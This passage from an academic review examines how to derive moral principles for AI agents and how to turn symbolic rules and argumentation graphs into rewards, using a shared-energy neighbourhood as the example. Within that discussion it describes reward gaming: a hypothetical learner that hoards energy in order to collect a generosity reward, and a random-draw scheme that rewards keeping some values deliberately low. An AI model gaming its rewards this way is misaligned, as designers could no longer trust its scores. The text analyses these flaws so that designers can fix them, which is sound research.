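Another approach derives principles from judgments about particular cases. Anderson and Anderson, in *GenEth* (2014), argue that autonomous systems should follow explicit principles reached through a consensus of ethicists. Their program prompts ethicists to identify the relevant features of a dilemma, the duties at stake and the right action. It then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. The rule must cover every case in which the ethicists preferred an action and none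 in which they rejected it, without being more specific than necessary.

For the neighbourhood, suppose ethicists compare giving one home a larger share with sharing equally. They score the difference on two duties, preventing harm and keeping comfort equal:

- For a home with a ventilator in a severe shortage, a larger share scores +3 on harm and −1 on equality. The ethicists prefer it.
- For a home with a sauna, it scores 0 on harm and −1 on equality. The ethicists reject it.

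A program could conclude that a larger share is right whenever it scores at least +1 on harm. The ethicists then consider a home whose ventilator has a charged backup battery, where a larger share scores +1 on harm and −2 on equality. They reject the larger share, so the principle has to change. It would have stood if nobody had thought of the backup battery. The program could raise the harm threshold to +2, or keep it at +1 and refuse any larger share that scores below −1 on equality. Both versions fit all three cases, but they give different answers for a case scoring +3 on harm and −2 on equality. The program has no grounds to choose between them until the ethicists judge a case like that.

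A few well-chosen cases can be enough to learn a general principle. In an earlier medical system from the same line of research, four training cases produced a principle that covered the other 14 of the 18 possible cases. In a later test, ethicists agreed with the system's judgments on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is encouraging evidence that the system reflects what ethicists think, but patients and residents might have answered differently.

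The later journal version of *GenEth* defends relying on consensus by suggesting that people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. That is plausible for a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. But the neighbourhood's agents take electricity from one household to benefit another, so they raise questions about how neighbours should treat one another, which are harder to agree on.

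When a norm changes, the judgments in some old cases also become wrong. If ethicists once judged that a home with a ventilator should get an equal share and now judge that it should not, no principle can fit both answers. Designers have to review the old cases as well as add new ones.

In reflective equilibrium, a method from philosophy, people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases to fit each other. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proposes using this method to develop ethical machines and gives the example of allocating donated kidneys. Designers might begin with the principle of maximising the number of transplants. Several allocations may reach that maximum, so they add a rule that favours patients in better general health. When they test the program on patient data, they may find that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to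 have more illnesses besides kidney disease. The designers then try to state what was wrong with that result, revise the principle and test it again, until the principles match people's considered judgments.

Residents could revise the medical priority in the same way. They might start with "homes with medical equipment come first" and try it on a home with a newborn baby and no equipment. If they think this home should also come first, they may realise that they care about how dangerous it is for a home to lose power. They could then base the rule on that danger and check whether it still gives the right answer for a home whose ventilator has a full battery. Sometimes they should change the judgment and keep the rule. If residents object to giving priority to an unpopular household but can find no relevant difference between it and the others, they should probably drop the objection.

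This procedure makes the rules and judgments consistent with each other, but people's prejudices can also be consistent. A neighbourhood that cared little about poorer households might see no problem with the kidney program. Whether the procedure exposes such prejudices depends largely on who tests the rules and whether they look for people the rules harm.

### Combining stakeholders' arguments

Reflective equilibrium works best when people share enough judgments to settle on one set of principles. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) designed a system for stakeholders who continue to disagree. It represents each stakeholder by a set of norms, constructs arguments from those norms and works out which arguments can be accepted together. Liao and colleagues reject both majority polls and any fixed rule that puts the law above the manufacturer or the user above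 the regulator.

Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The norms support conflicting arguments:

- The family's norms require the house to alert the parents, and then to leave the police out of it.
- The manufacturer's norms protect customers' privacy unless the law requires a report.
- The law classes the smoking as illegal and requires the house to alert the police.
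- The teenager claims that the legal rule does not apply to medical use, but an observation that the use is recreational defeats this argument.

The system builds an argumentation graph, with arrows showing which argument attacks which. It then looks for the largest sets of arguments that do not attack one another and that counter every attack from outside. Two sets meet these conditions, one for calling the police and one against.

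The system chooses between them using a ranking of values in which legality comes first and health last. Liao and colleagues consider two ways to compare the sets. On the "democratic" comparison, a set is at least as good as its rival if its highest value ranks at least as high as the rival's highest. The set for calling the police wins because it promotes legality. The "elitist" comparison applies the same test to each set's lowest value. Both sets promote health, so they tie.

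This approach avoids the contradiction that majority voting can produce, because the system never accepts two arguments that attack each other. But whether the house calls the police depends on the ranking of values, which Liao and colleagues assume someone has already supplied. The democratic comparison involves no votes, despite its name. Parents who object to calling the police would probably also object to ranking legality above their family's autonomy, so the stakeholders would disagree about the ranking instead.

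Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, developed the design further. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis that builds on it, describes a strategy that ranks stakeholders only as a last resort:

1. The system checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter.
2. If they do not, it combines the stakeholders' norms and looks for conclusions that no stakeholder could have reached alone.
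3. If the conflict remains, it applies rules that determine whose view takes precedence in that context.

Combining the stakeholders' norms could help the neighbourhood. A regulator might require the agents to protect homes that depend on electricity for survival, without listing the machines that qualify. A hospital might classify home ventilators as life support but have no rule about sharing power. Together, these norms imply that the agents must protect homes with ventilators. Someone must decide whose norms take precedence in the remaining disputes, but the choice can depend on the situation, with the hospital prevailing on medical questions and the residents on comfort.

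As with separate judging agents, designers can edit the residents' norms without changing the regulator's. Somebody still has to write those norms, and stakeholders who disagree with how the designers have represented their views need a way to correct the representation.

### Extracting arguments from past decisions

Writing out every norm and its exceptions takes a lot of work, so Alcaraz developed ARIA, an algorithm that extracts arguments from records of past decisions. Each record lists the facts of a situation and whether someone took a particular action. ARIA turns each possible fact into an argument and searches for a pattern of attacks between arguments that reproduces the decisions.

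In the neighbourhood, the records could be residents' overrides, and the action could be giving way to a neighbour. ARIA uses a built-in argument against giving way. "The neighbour has a ventilator" might attack that argument, which makes giving way acceptable. "My own battery is empty" might in turn attack the ventilator argument. The search starts with no attacks and tries adding one at a time. It ranks graphs by how few wrong predictions they make and breaks ties in favour of the graph with fewer attacks.

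Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classification method that does not produce arguments. Both learned from 70% of each dataset and predicted the remaining 30%. The accuracies are averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | Records | Support vector machine | ARIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Congressional votes | 435 | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 57.8% | 79.3% |
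| Iris flowers | 150 | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Wine | 178 | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 383 | 93.5% | 94.3% |

ARIA averages 91.5% against the baseline's 89.5%, but only because the baseline did badly on the heart disease data. On the other five datasets, ARIA's average is about two points lower, which may be acceptable in exchange for a readable result. Two variants, one that can also use the absence of a fact and one that lets arguments support each other, had similar averages but took longer to run. None of the six datasets concerns moral norms, so the figures are mainly evidence that ARIA can find patterns.

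A seventh dataset comes closer to moral judgment. It contains 200 decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. On one test set, ARIA's graph predicted 98.4% of the choices. In one scenario, the car can save two people who are crossing legally or five who are crossing illegally, and the graph favours the two. The explanation is that the people spared were crossing legally and that both groups included the same number of children. In the variant with supporting arguments, the explanation mentions only the legal crossing.

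Such an explanation is short enough to show to stakeholders, and many of them would object to it because three extra deaths counted for less than a traffic offence. Awad and colleagues discuss a similar use of machine learning in hospitals, where an algorithm could reveal unstated factors in past decisions about scarce beds and ventilators. They argue that ethicists and clinicians, with public input, would have to decide which factors to keep, since some might be sound criteria and others biases. ARIA's arguments also describe how people decided without showing whether they decided well.

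Old records also reflect old norms. Alcaraz surveyed other methods for extracting norms, many of which can adapt as norms change, but left that ability out of the thesis's own system because the system extracts norms only once. To use ARIA for revision, designers would have to run it again on recent decisions and compare the two graphs. They would then propose any new attack, such as one from "the neighbour has a ventilator", to the residents.

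### Asking the public about written principles

Extraction from records leaves out people whose decisions nobody recorded. Two AI companies have tried asking members of the public what their language models should do. In the study by Huang and colleagues, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants voted on one another's statements using Polis, an online discussion platform, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

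The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical and offensive statements, which left 275. They also removed statements that they thought training on principles could not implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". In the neighbourhood, this kind of filtering could lead a designer to discard medical priority as unworkable just because the judging agents can't yet observe medical equipment.

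Huang and colleagues then grouped the participants by their voting patterns and scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus". With two groups, A and B, the score is:

GAC = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

Each probability is the estimated chance that a member of the group agrees with the statement. One group was nearly twice as large as the other. If everyone in the larger group and a fifth of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 72% of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.2. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which understates how much the formula protects the smaller group. But the formula protects only minorities that appear as a group in the voting data, and three homes with ventilators among 80 probably would not.

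The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They chose 95 to match Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length. The public therefore had no say in how much agreement a principle needed. The cut-off does help with the voting paradox, since each group's estimated support for an accepted statement was at least 72.3%. If everyone had voted consistently on every statement, no three accepted statements could have contradicted one another, although four could.

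The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and performed about equally well in language and mathematics. These results suggest that public input need not make a model worse, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model does what the public asked. *C3AI* (2025) likewise notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles in their constitutions.

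For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge particular answers instead of general principles. It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI also had a language model rank the responses according to the Model Spec, the company's written guidelines for its models. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

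The 80% figure is only a rough measure of support for the guidelines. The ranking model had already learned from human preference data, so its rankings may have matched participants' partly for that reason. OpenAI also notes that the guidelines leave room for interpretation and that a different model might rank the responses differently.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, including that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read the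 responses of a much larger group so closely.

Some proposals clarified the wording of the guidelines and others changed a principle. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or infeasible. The reviewers considered risks that participants had little reason to think about when ranking single answers, such as whether a permissive rule could enable large-scale political manipulation. Such risks are a good reason not to adopt popular proposals automatically. However, the company made the final decision, and participants had no vote on it.

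OpenAI also did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. With 80 households, designers can check this fairly easily. They can show residents the new rule with a few example shortages and who would get less power in each. They can also ask residents in homes with ventilators whether the rule covers the equipment they depend on.

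## How a judgment module turns rules into rewards

Once residents have agreed on a rule, the judging agents still have to turn it into a numerical reward, because the learner can only use numbers. Two judgment modules with identical rules can lead to different behaviour if they calculate the reward differently. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a chapter of Chaput's thesis, describes two designs, one using logic rules and the other using arguments that can defeat one another.

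### Judging with logic rules

The logic-based design, LAJIMA (Logic-based Agents for Judging Morally-embedded Actions), is the one that Chaput and colleagues published in 2021. It turns each action into a reward in five steps:

1. Each judging agent, or judge, turns the learner's observations into symbols. A battery reading of 0.27 becomes "storage(0.27)".
2. It does the same with the six quantities in the learner's action. The learner chooses numbers between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies them by the building's range. For a household with a range of 2,500 watt-hours, 0.78 becomes "consumegrid(1950)".
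3. The judge checks each quantity against its rules and labels it moral, immoral or neutral. Under environmental sustainability, for example, buying up to 100 watts from the national grid is moral and buying more is immoral. A quantity that no rule covers is neutral.
4. The judge computes its score as moral / (moral + immoral). If every label is neutral, the score is 0.5.
5. The system averages the judges' scores, and the learner receives the result as its reward.

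The thesis gives an example with two judges and an action made up of only three quantities. One judge returns {moral, neutral, neutral}, which scores 1/(1 + 0) = 1. The other returns {immoral, immoral, moral}, which scores 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. The reward is the average, 2/3.

The judges in this example disagree about the first quantity, but the learner cannot detect this from its reward, which would also have been 2/3 if both judges had labelled two quantities moral and one immoral.

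The formula leaves out neutral labels, so an action with one moral quantity and five neutral ones scores 1, the same as an action with six moral quantities. The learner then cannot earn a higher score from that judge, however much its action could still improve. With six quantities, a judge can return only 13 different scores.

### Judging with arguments

*AJAR* (Alcaraz and others, 2023), the argument-based design, gives each judge an argumentation graph for its moral value. Designers mark each argument as a pro, a con, or neutral. Pros count towards calling the action moral, cons count against it, and neutral arguments matter only because they can attack other arguments. Each argument also has a condition that determines when it applies.

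The judge first removes the arguments that do not apply. Suppose the graph contains "the agent consumed 10% more than the average" and similar arguments for 20% and 30%. If the agent consumed 27% more, the judge keeps the arguments for 10% and 20% and deletes the one for 30%, along with any attacks from it.

The judge then works out which of the remaining arguments to accept. The thesis illustrates this with three arguments:

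- A: "The agent did not consume too much."
- B: "The agent consumed more than the average of all agents." This attacks A.
- C: "The agent had been in short supply for several time steps." This attacks B.

Nothing attacks C, so the judge accepts it. C attacks B, so the judge rejects B. That removes the only attack on A, so the judge accepts A. If the agent had not been short of energy, the judge would have deleted C at the start, accepted B and rejected A.

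A and C form the grounded extension, which a judge finds by first accepting every argument that nothing attacks and rejecting every argument that those attack. The judge then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, which a judge can compute quickly. The judge therefore never has to choose between rival sets of arguments, as the smart home did when one set supported calling the police and another did not. But some conflicts stay unresolved. Suppose "the agent gave way to a ventilator" and "the agent left its own household cold" attack each other, and nothing else attacks either of them. The judge can't accept either argument without first rejecting the other, so it counts neither. Alcaraz warns that this method can produce undesired behaviour on graphs with mutual attacks or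 cycles, and recommends other kinds of extension for them.

Attacks let designers add an exception without rewriting the original rule. In a hypothetical example from the thesis, a learner hoards energy at one step so that it can earn a high reward for generosity by giving it away at the next. Designers could add the argument "the agent stored a lot of energy at the previous step" and have it attack "the agent gave energy". Giving would still count in the learner's favour, except after hoarding.

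The two designs also give their judges different information. LAJIMA's judges see only what the learner they are judging sees, so they cannot compare its consumption with the average. AJAR's judges see the state of the whole neighbourhood and every building's actions. Whoever runs AJAR's judges can therefore see the residents' data, although the residents still can't see one another's.

### Counting the accepted arguments

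A judgment function turns the accepted arguments into a score. The thesis's "simple" function is the ratio that LAJIMA uses, applied to arguments instead of labels:

J_simple = pros / (pros + cons), or 0.5 if there are none of either

Its "grad" function starts at 0.5, moves up a notch for each accepted pro and moves down a notch for each accepted con:

J_grad = 0.5 + 0.5 · (pros / all pros) − 0.5 · (cons / all cons)

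Here "all pros" and "all cons" include every such argument in the full graph, whether or not it applies at this step. For a graph with four pros and four cons, the two functions give these scores:

| Accepted arguments | Simple | Grad |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 pros, 0 cons | 1 | 1 |
| 3 pros, 0 cons | 1 | 0.875 |
| 1 pro, 0 cons | 1 | 0.625 |
| 2 pros, 1 con | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| 2 pros, 2 cons | 0.5 | 0.5 |
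| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 pros, 1 con | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0 pros, 4 cons | 0 | 0 |

The simple function gives one pro the same score as four when there are no cons, and one con the same score as four when there are no pros. A learner that behaves badly in four ways therefore gains nothing by correcting three of them. The grad function rewards each correction, but it gives one pro alone the same score as two pros and a con. Both functions give an evenly balanced dispute the same score as an action with no arguments for or against it.

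Grad also assumes that all the arguments could hold at once. If two of the four pros exclude each other, the best possible score is 0.875. The lower maximum does no harm within one value, since the learner only needs to rank actions by score, but it can distort comparisons between values. When designers revise the graph, they also need to remember that adding a pro makes each existing pro count for less.

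The thesis tests three more functions. One is grad without the rescaling, so its scores run from −1 to 1. Another compares the accepted arguments with the largest number accepted together so far, which means the same action can score less later in a run. The last, "offset", is the smaller of 1 and (1 + pros) / (1 + cons). It gives a perfect score whenever there are at least as many pros as cons, even if there are none of either.

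Learners reached average rewards above 0.9 with every function, and slightly higher rewards with offset, grad and simple. But the experiments measured success by the rewards themselves, and a generous function makes high rewards easier to earn. The results therefore show that learners can follow each function, but not which function produces the best behaviour.

### Combining the judges' scores

The aggregation function then combines the scores for the different values into one reward. The average is the obvious choice, but the thesis also tests the minimum, which makes the learner concentrate on whichever value it currently scores worst on.

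Whether the reward is the average or the minimum of the scores affects which compromises the agents learn. Suppose a household can keep its energy, give it to a neighbour or split it. Keeping it scores 1 on security of supply and 0 on inclusiveness, giving it away scores 0 and 1, and splitting it scores 0.5 on both. If all three options score 1 on affordability and sustainability, each averages 0.75, so a learner rewarded with the average has no reason to prefer any of them. The minimum is 0 for keeping or giving and 0.5 for splitting, so a learner rewarded with the minimum will split. Neither function prioritises a neighbour with a ventilator unless the rules do.

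Using the minimum score as the reward has a serious weakness when one value is impossible to satisfy. If a badly designed graph holds inclusiveness at 0.2 whatever the household does, the reward stays at 0.2 as long as the other scores are higher. The household could double its comfort or halve its bill without changing the reward, so the learner cannot tell that either result is an improvement. A few such steps would do little damage, but a faulty graph blocks learning for as long as it stays in use.

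To get around this, Chaput proposed drawing one judge's score at random and using it as the reward. Low scores are more likely to come up:

P(choose judge j) = (1 − score of j) / (sum of 1 − score over all judges)

With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the lowest has a 75% chance of becoming the reward, and the others have chances of about 17% and 8%. The learner therefore gets some feedback on the other values too. However, the same action can now earn different rewards, so the learner needs more trials to estimate the action's worth.

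The formula also has a less obvious problem. Suppose inclusiveness stays at 0.2 and the other three values have equal scores. The average reward that a learner can expect is then:

| Score on each of the other three values | Average | Minimum | Weighted random draw |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

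As the other scores approach 1, their chance of selection shrinks towards zero, and the learner receives the 0.2 more often. It does best, on average, by keeping the other three values a little below 0.75. The random draw lets the learner make progress where the minimum does not, but discourages it from raising those three values to 1. The average avoids this problem, although it allows a learner to neglect inclusiveness.

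Any single number also hides conflicts between moral values. Chaput (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, compares actions by their long-run scores on four moral values. One action scores [3, 4, 3.5, 3] and another [5, 3, 2.5, 3]. Each is better than the other on at least one value, but both average 3.375. Chaput therefore proposes giving the learner all four scores, so that it can recognise such dilemmas and ask its user which trade-off they prefer. The user would set thresholds for what is acceptable on each value, and the system would group similar situations so that it didn't have to ask every time.

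Someone still has to decide how much say users should have. A household could set its thresholds so that its agent ignores inclusiveness, harming homes that need more power in a shortage. The thesis raises this possibility but doesn't settle whether the designers should prevent it.

Alcaraz now calls AJAR's way of combining scores "largely arbitrary" and also objects that it can let task rewards outweigh moral rules. AJAR can include a reward for the agent's ordinary task, such as supplying its own building, alongside the moral scores. If the task reward has no upper limit, a large enough reward will always make breaking a rule worthwhile.

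In Alcaraz's later design, π-NoCCHIO, the judge checks one norm at a time and uses arguments to determine whether an exception applies. For example, an agent must not stop on the road unless it is a taxi, but this exception lapses if the taxi is off duty, there is a parking space nearby or the road is high-speed. For each norm, the judge returns −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the system adds up these values. The learner estimates future violations separately from future task rewards and gives priority to avoiding violations.

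In the neighbourhood, this would stop an agent from trading away a ventilator's power for a large saving on its bill. But counting violations treats them all as equally serious unless the designers weight each norm. In *Normative Profiles in Reinforcement Learning* (in press in 2026), Alcaraz, Ceci and Bianculli observe that agents face a dilemma whenever they balance norms against completing a task, even if the norms don't conflict with each other.

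Instead of a number, the judge in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) returns the obligation that the agent broke and the fact that gave rise to it. The agent then updates its moral reasoning so that it applies the correction in later situations with the same morally relevant facts. For the energy agents, the feedback might be "you should have given way, because your neighbour has a ventilator". This is much more informative than a reward of 0.4, and a person could provide it directly. However, the agent must be able to reason with obligations, which an ordinary reinforcement learner can't do.

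### Threshold rules and coarse rewards

The main technical weakness of both designs is that many rules depend on a threshold. Suppose a rule treats consumption as moral only if it is no more than 10% above the average. A learner that consumes 20% above the average tries a different action and gets down to 12%. Despite the improvement, it is still over the limit, so the judge's verdict does not change. The learner may then abandon the new action and try another, perhaps one that raises its consumption.

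A mathematical reward avoids this problem. If the penalty is the amount consumed beyond 110% of the average, every watt-hour saved reduces it. The learner can then approach the limit gradually instead of having to find an action that meets it by chance.

Designers can reduce the problem in AJAR by using several thresholds. With cons for exceeding the average by 10%, 15% and 20%, an agent that goes from 22% to 12% above it removes two of the three cons. The grad function raises its score from 0 to 0.33, assuming no pros apply. The simple function still gives 0 for both actions, so extra thresholds help only if the judgment function counts them. More thresholds would make the reward smoother but the graph larger and harder to read.

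The thesis suggests weighted arguments as a more thorough remedy. In AJAR, a successful attack removes an argument completely, but in a weighted graph, it may only weaken the argument. A common method divides an argument's initial weight by one plus the total strength of its attackers. Suppose "the agent shared fairly" has a weight of 1, and "the agent consumed too much" attacks it with a strength of 0.5. The judge then gives the fair-sharing argument a strength of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, instead of discarding it.

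Weights solve the threshold problem only if the attacker's strength varies with the amount of excess consumption. If the attacker has a strength of 0.5 whenever consumption is more than 10% above average, fair sharing has a strength of 0.67 at both 20% and 12%. If the attacker's strength is instead 0.20 at 20% and 0.12 at 12%, the strength of fair sharing rises from 0.83 to 0.89 as consumption falls, and the learner gets credit for the improvement. But designers then have to write a formula that converts consumption into strength, and the arguments were meant to spare people from reading formulas.

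They also have to choose the weights. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, proposes estimating them from cases in which people already know whether an action is required, permitted or forbidden. Residents could then judge actions in example shortages instead of debating whether medical need should weigh 0.7 or 0.8.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) grades whole policies instead of individual arguments. It uses arguments to decide which outcomes are unacceptable under a moral theory, and scores a policy by its probability of reaching one. If no policy is fully acceptable, it chooses the one with the lowest probability. This score gives credit for making a bad outcome less likely, but not for making it less severe. For example, an agent certain to exceed a limit would get no credit for exceeding it by less.

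Software already uses graded arguments for other purposes. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) uses language models to generate arguments about yes-or-no questions, and each argument has a strength between 0 and 1. People can inspect and contest the arguments behind a decision. However, the system makes one decision at a time and does not train a learner over thousands of steps.

At the start of 2026, graded arguments were still only planned for AJAR itself. That January, *Vers l’explication du comportement d’agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) presented ECIÉA, a two-year project that would begin by developing them during an internship that year. The test environment is a simulated garden where agents plant and sell flowers while trying to limit pollution and preserve biodiversity. Its argument-based rewards were still "to be defined", and the project used ordinary formulas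 in their place. For example, an agent that picked a flower received a reward equal to the flower's price divided by the highest price of any flower.

### Whether laypeople can read rules and graphs

Rewards from rules are coarser than rewards from formulas, so their main advantage must be that people can understand and revise them. Chaput and colleagues claimed this advantage for logic rules, and the thesis suggests that graphs may be even easier for laypeople. It cites Mycin, an early expert system for medical diagnosis. Mycin could show doctors the rules behind its conclusions, but they still found its reasoning hard to understand and had trouble adding their own knowledge.

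Graphs should help because an arrow shows directly that one consideration overrides another, which a reader might have to work out from a long list of rules. *Argumentation Reward Designer*, a visual editor for AJAR, lets people place arguments on a grid, draw attacks between them and export the result as code. A nurse could draw an exception for charged backup batteries without learning to program, although someone would still have to program the condition that detects such a battery.

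Graphs can also help people find out why an agent behaves as it does. AJAR's code records how often the judge accepts each argument. In the hoarding example, a designer might see rewards alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 without knowing why. The record for each step would show "stored too much energy" when the reward was low and "gave a lot of energy" when it was high.

But Chaput acknowledges not having tested whether laypeople find graphs easier. The Mycin example shows that rules can be hard to read, but not that a graph of the same content would have been clearer. The three-argument example fits into one sentence: "High consumption counts against an agent unless it has been short of energy for a while." Many residents would probably find that easier to read than three boxes and two arrows. Graphs may be easier only when there are too many exceptions to fit in a sentence, and by then the graph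 will be complicated too.

Studies of related tools do not make the comparison designers need. In *Web-Gorgias-B*, Spanoudakis, Kostis and Mania (2021) built a web tool that lets people with little or no knowledge of logic programming write argument-based policies as tables. Its evaluators were students, web developers and argumentation experts, who are more technically confident than many residents would be. Writing a policy is also different from understanding someone else's. In *On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation*, Mardah, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) consider graphs as an aid to interpreting text, a task that does not require readers to work out how a judge will score an action.

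The ECIÉA project plans to study the question in 2027. Chaput intends to develop explanations as a dialogue about the arguments behind a reward, and to design an experiment on whether non-specialists understand AJAR's judgments. It would be useful to give some residents the rules as text and others the same rules as a graph, then ask both groups which of two actions would earn the higher reward. Asking them to find and correct a faulty rule would test whether they could help revise the rules.

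Even a perfectly clear graph would omit information residents need. It shows which arguments defeat which, but not how the judge counts the undefeated arguments or how the system combines the values. A resident could understand the whole graph and still not know whether an agent gets a larger reward for giving way to a ventilator or for cutting its own household's bill.

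## Revising rules, arguments and values in the module

Residents who want a different outcome rarely ask for a particular edit. A request such as "Homes with ventilators should come first" could be implemented as a looser limit on consumption, an exception for some homes, or a new judging agent for health. These edits produce different rewards, sometimes for homes that nobody meant to affect.

### Choosing the size of the edit

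From smallest to largest, designers can make five kinds of edit:

| Edit | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Move a threshold | Raise the consumption limit from 10% to 15% above average | People accept the rule but find the limit too strict or too lax |
| Add an exception | Excuse homes that run medical equipment | The rule works except in one kind of case that the judge can recognise |
| Reorder priorities | Let giving way to a ventilator outweigh leaving one's own household cold | People accept both considerations but disagree with the one that wins |
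| Add or remove a rule | Count hoarding against a home | People object to conduct that no rule covers, or no longer mind conduct that a rule penalises |
| Add or remove a value | Add a judge for health | A new concern fits under none of the existing values, or people have dropped an old one |

Even changing a threshold can introduce errors. In the logic-based design, the 100-watt limit on buying from the national grid takes two lines of code, one for moral purchases and one for immoral ones. If a designer wants to raise the limit to 150 watts but changes only the line for moral purchases, a purchase of 120 watts matches both lines, and the judge still labels it immoral because a violation overrides support. If the designer changes only the line for immoral purchases, the same purchase matches neither line and becomes neutral.

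Designers set priorities within a graph by choosing the direction of the attacks. If "gave way to a ventilator" and "left its own household cold" attack each other, deleting the attack on the ventilator argument gives that argument priority. Designers can't prioritize one value over another this way, because each value has its own graph and the average treats all the judges alike. To do that, they would have to weight the judges or replace the average with a suitable method from social choice theory. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* mentions such methods but calls for more research on using them to set rewards, because they were developed for making decisions.

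*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) classifies revisions by whether they relax a set of norms, strengthen it or alter it in some other way. An exception to a prohibition relaxes it, while moving a threshold can relax or strengthen it. Relaxing a rule can harm others, since in a shortage a home that is allowed to consume more leaves less for the other homes.

Small edits are easier to check and undo, so designers should usually try them first. But if a rule needs a new exception after every shortage, the rule is probably wrong, and replacing it will keep the graph readable.

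### A worked exception for medical equipment

An equity judge might have two pros, "gave energy to a neighbour" and "made comfort more equal", and two cons, "consumed more than 10% above average" and "consumed more than 20% above average". If it uses the grad function, each accepted pro adds 0.25 to a starting score of 0.5 and each accepted con subtracts 0.25.

A home that consumes 25% above average triggers both cons. If no pros apply, it scores 0, even if it needed the extra power for a ventilator. The designers can change this in three steps:

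1. They add a record of which homes run medical equipment to the data that the judge receives.
2. They add a neutral argument, "this home runs medical equipment", which applies only to those homes.
3. They draw an attack from this argument to each of the two cons.

Nothing attacks the new argument, so the judge accepts it and rejects both cons. With no pros or cons left to count, the home scores 0.5:

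| Home | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25% above average, medical equipment | 0 | 0.5 |
| 25% above average, no medical equipment | 0 | 0 |
| 15% above average, no medical equipment | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average consumption, gave energy to a neighbour | 0.75 | 0.75 |

No other home's score changes, because grad does not count neutral arguments. If the designers had made the new argument a pro, the graph would have three pros, each worth about 0.17. The score of the neighbour who gave energy away would then drop from 0.75 to 0.67, and the home with medical equipment would earn credit just for having it. Deleting both cons would excuse every home and make grad divide by zero.

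The exception is still too broad. It excuses a home whose ventilator has a fully charged backup battery, so the designers might add another neutral argument, "the backup battery is charged", that attacks the medical argument. The judge would then accept the cons again, and the home would score 0. Alcaraz warns that working out what suspends a norm, and what brings it back into force, may be harder than writing the norm. For instance, the exception also excuses a home that runs both a ventilator and a sauna. The designers could fix this by subtracting the medical equipment's consumption before comparing the home with the average, but someone would have to measure that consumption.

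Also, a score of 0.5 stops penalising the home but does not reward neighbours for giving way, which is what residents mean when they say such homes should come first. The designers would need to add a new pro to reward this, and the existing pros would then count for less.

### Side effects on scores and weights

New cons dilute existing ones in the same way, so adding a prohibition can raise the scores of homes that consume too much. Suppose residents object to homes that fill their batteries just before a shortage, and the designers add a third con, "hoarded energy". Each con now subtracts about 0.17 instead of 0.25. Among homes that have never hoarded energy, one that consumes 15% above average rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and one that consumes 25% above average and has no medical equipment rises from 0 to 0.17.

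The thesis's remedy is to attack the pro for giving energy away, which doesn't change the weights if the attacking argument is neutral. A home that hoards and then gives energy to a neighbour scores 0.5 instead of 0.75. But a home that hoards and never gives anything away loses nothing. If residents object to hoarding itself, the designers need the con and must decide how to handle the dilution. They could keep each con at 0.25 and let a home with all three faults score −0.25, but this judge could then lower the combined reward more than the other judges can.

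The simple function avoids dilution, but under it a home with one fault and no pros would lose nothing by hoarding as well.

The same problem arises when designers add a value. Suppose three judges give an action 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. A fourth judge that gives it 0.2 lowers the average to 0.5. This drop does not mean that the home is behaving worse, because the action is the same. Each earlier judge's weight also falls from 1/3 to 1/4, so raising one of their scores by 0.3 now adds 0.075 to the reward instead of 0.1. The weights would fall even if the new judge gave a score of 0.6 and left the average unchanged.

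Averaging also weakens the medical exception. With four judges, raising the equity score from 0 to 0.5 adds only 0.125 to the home's reward.

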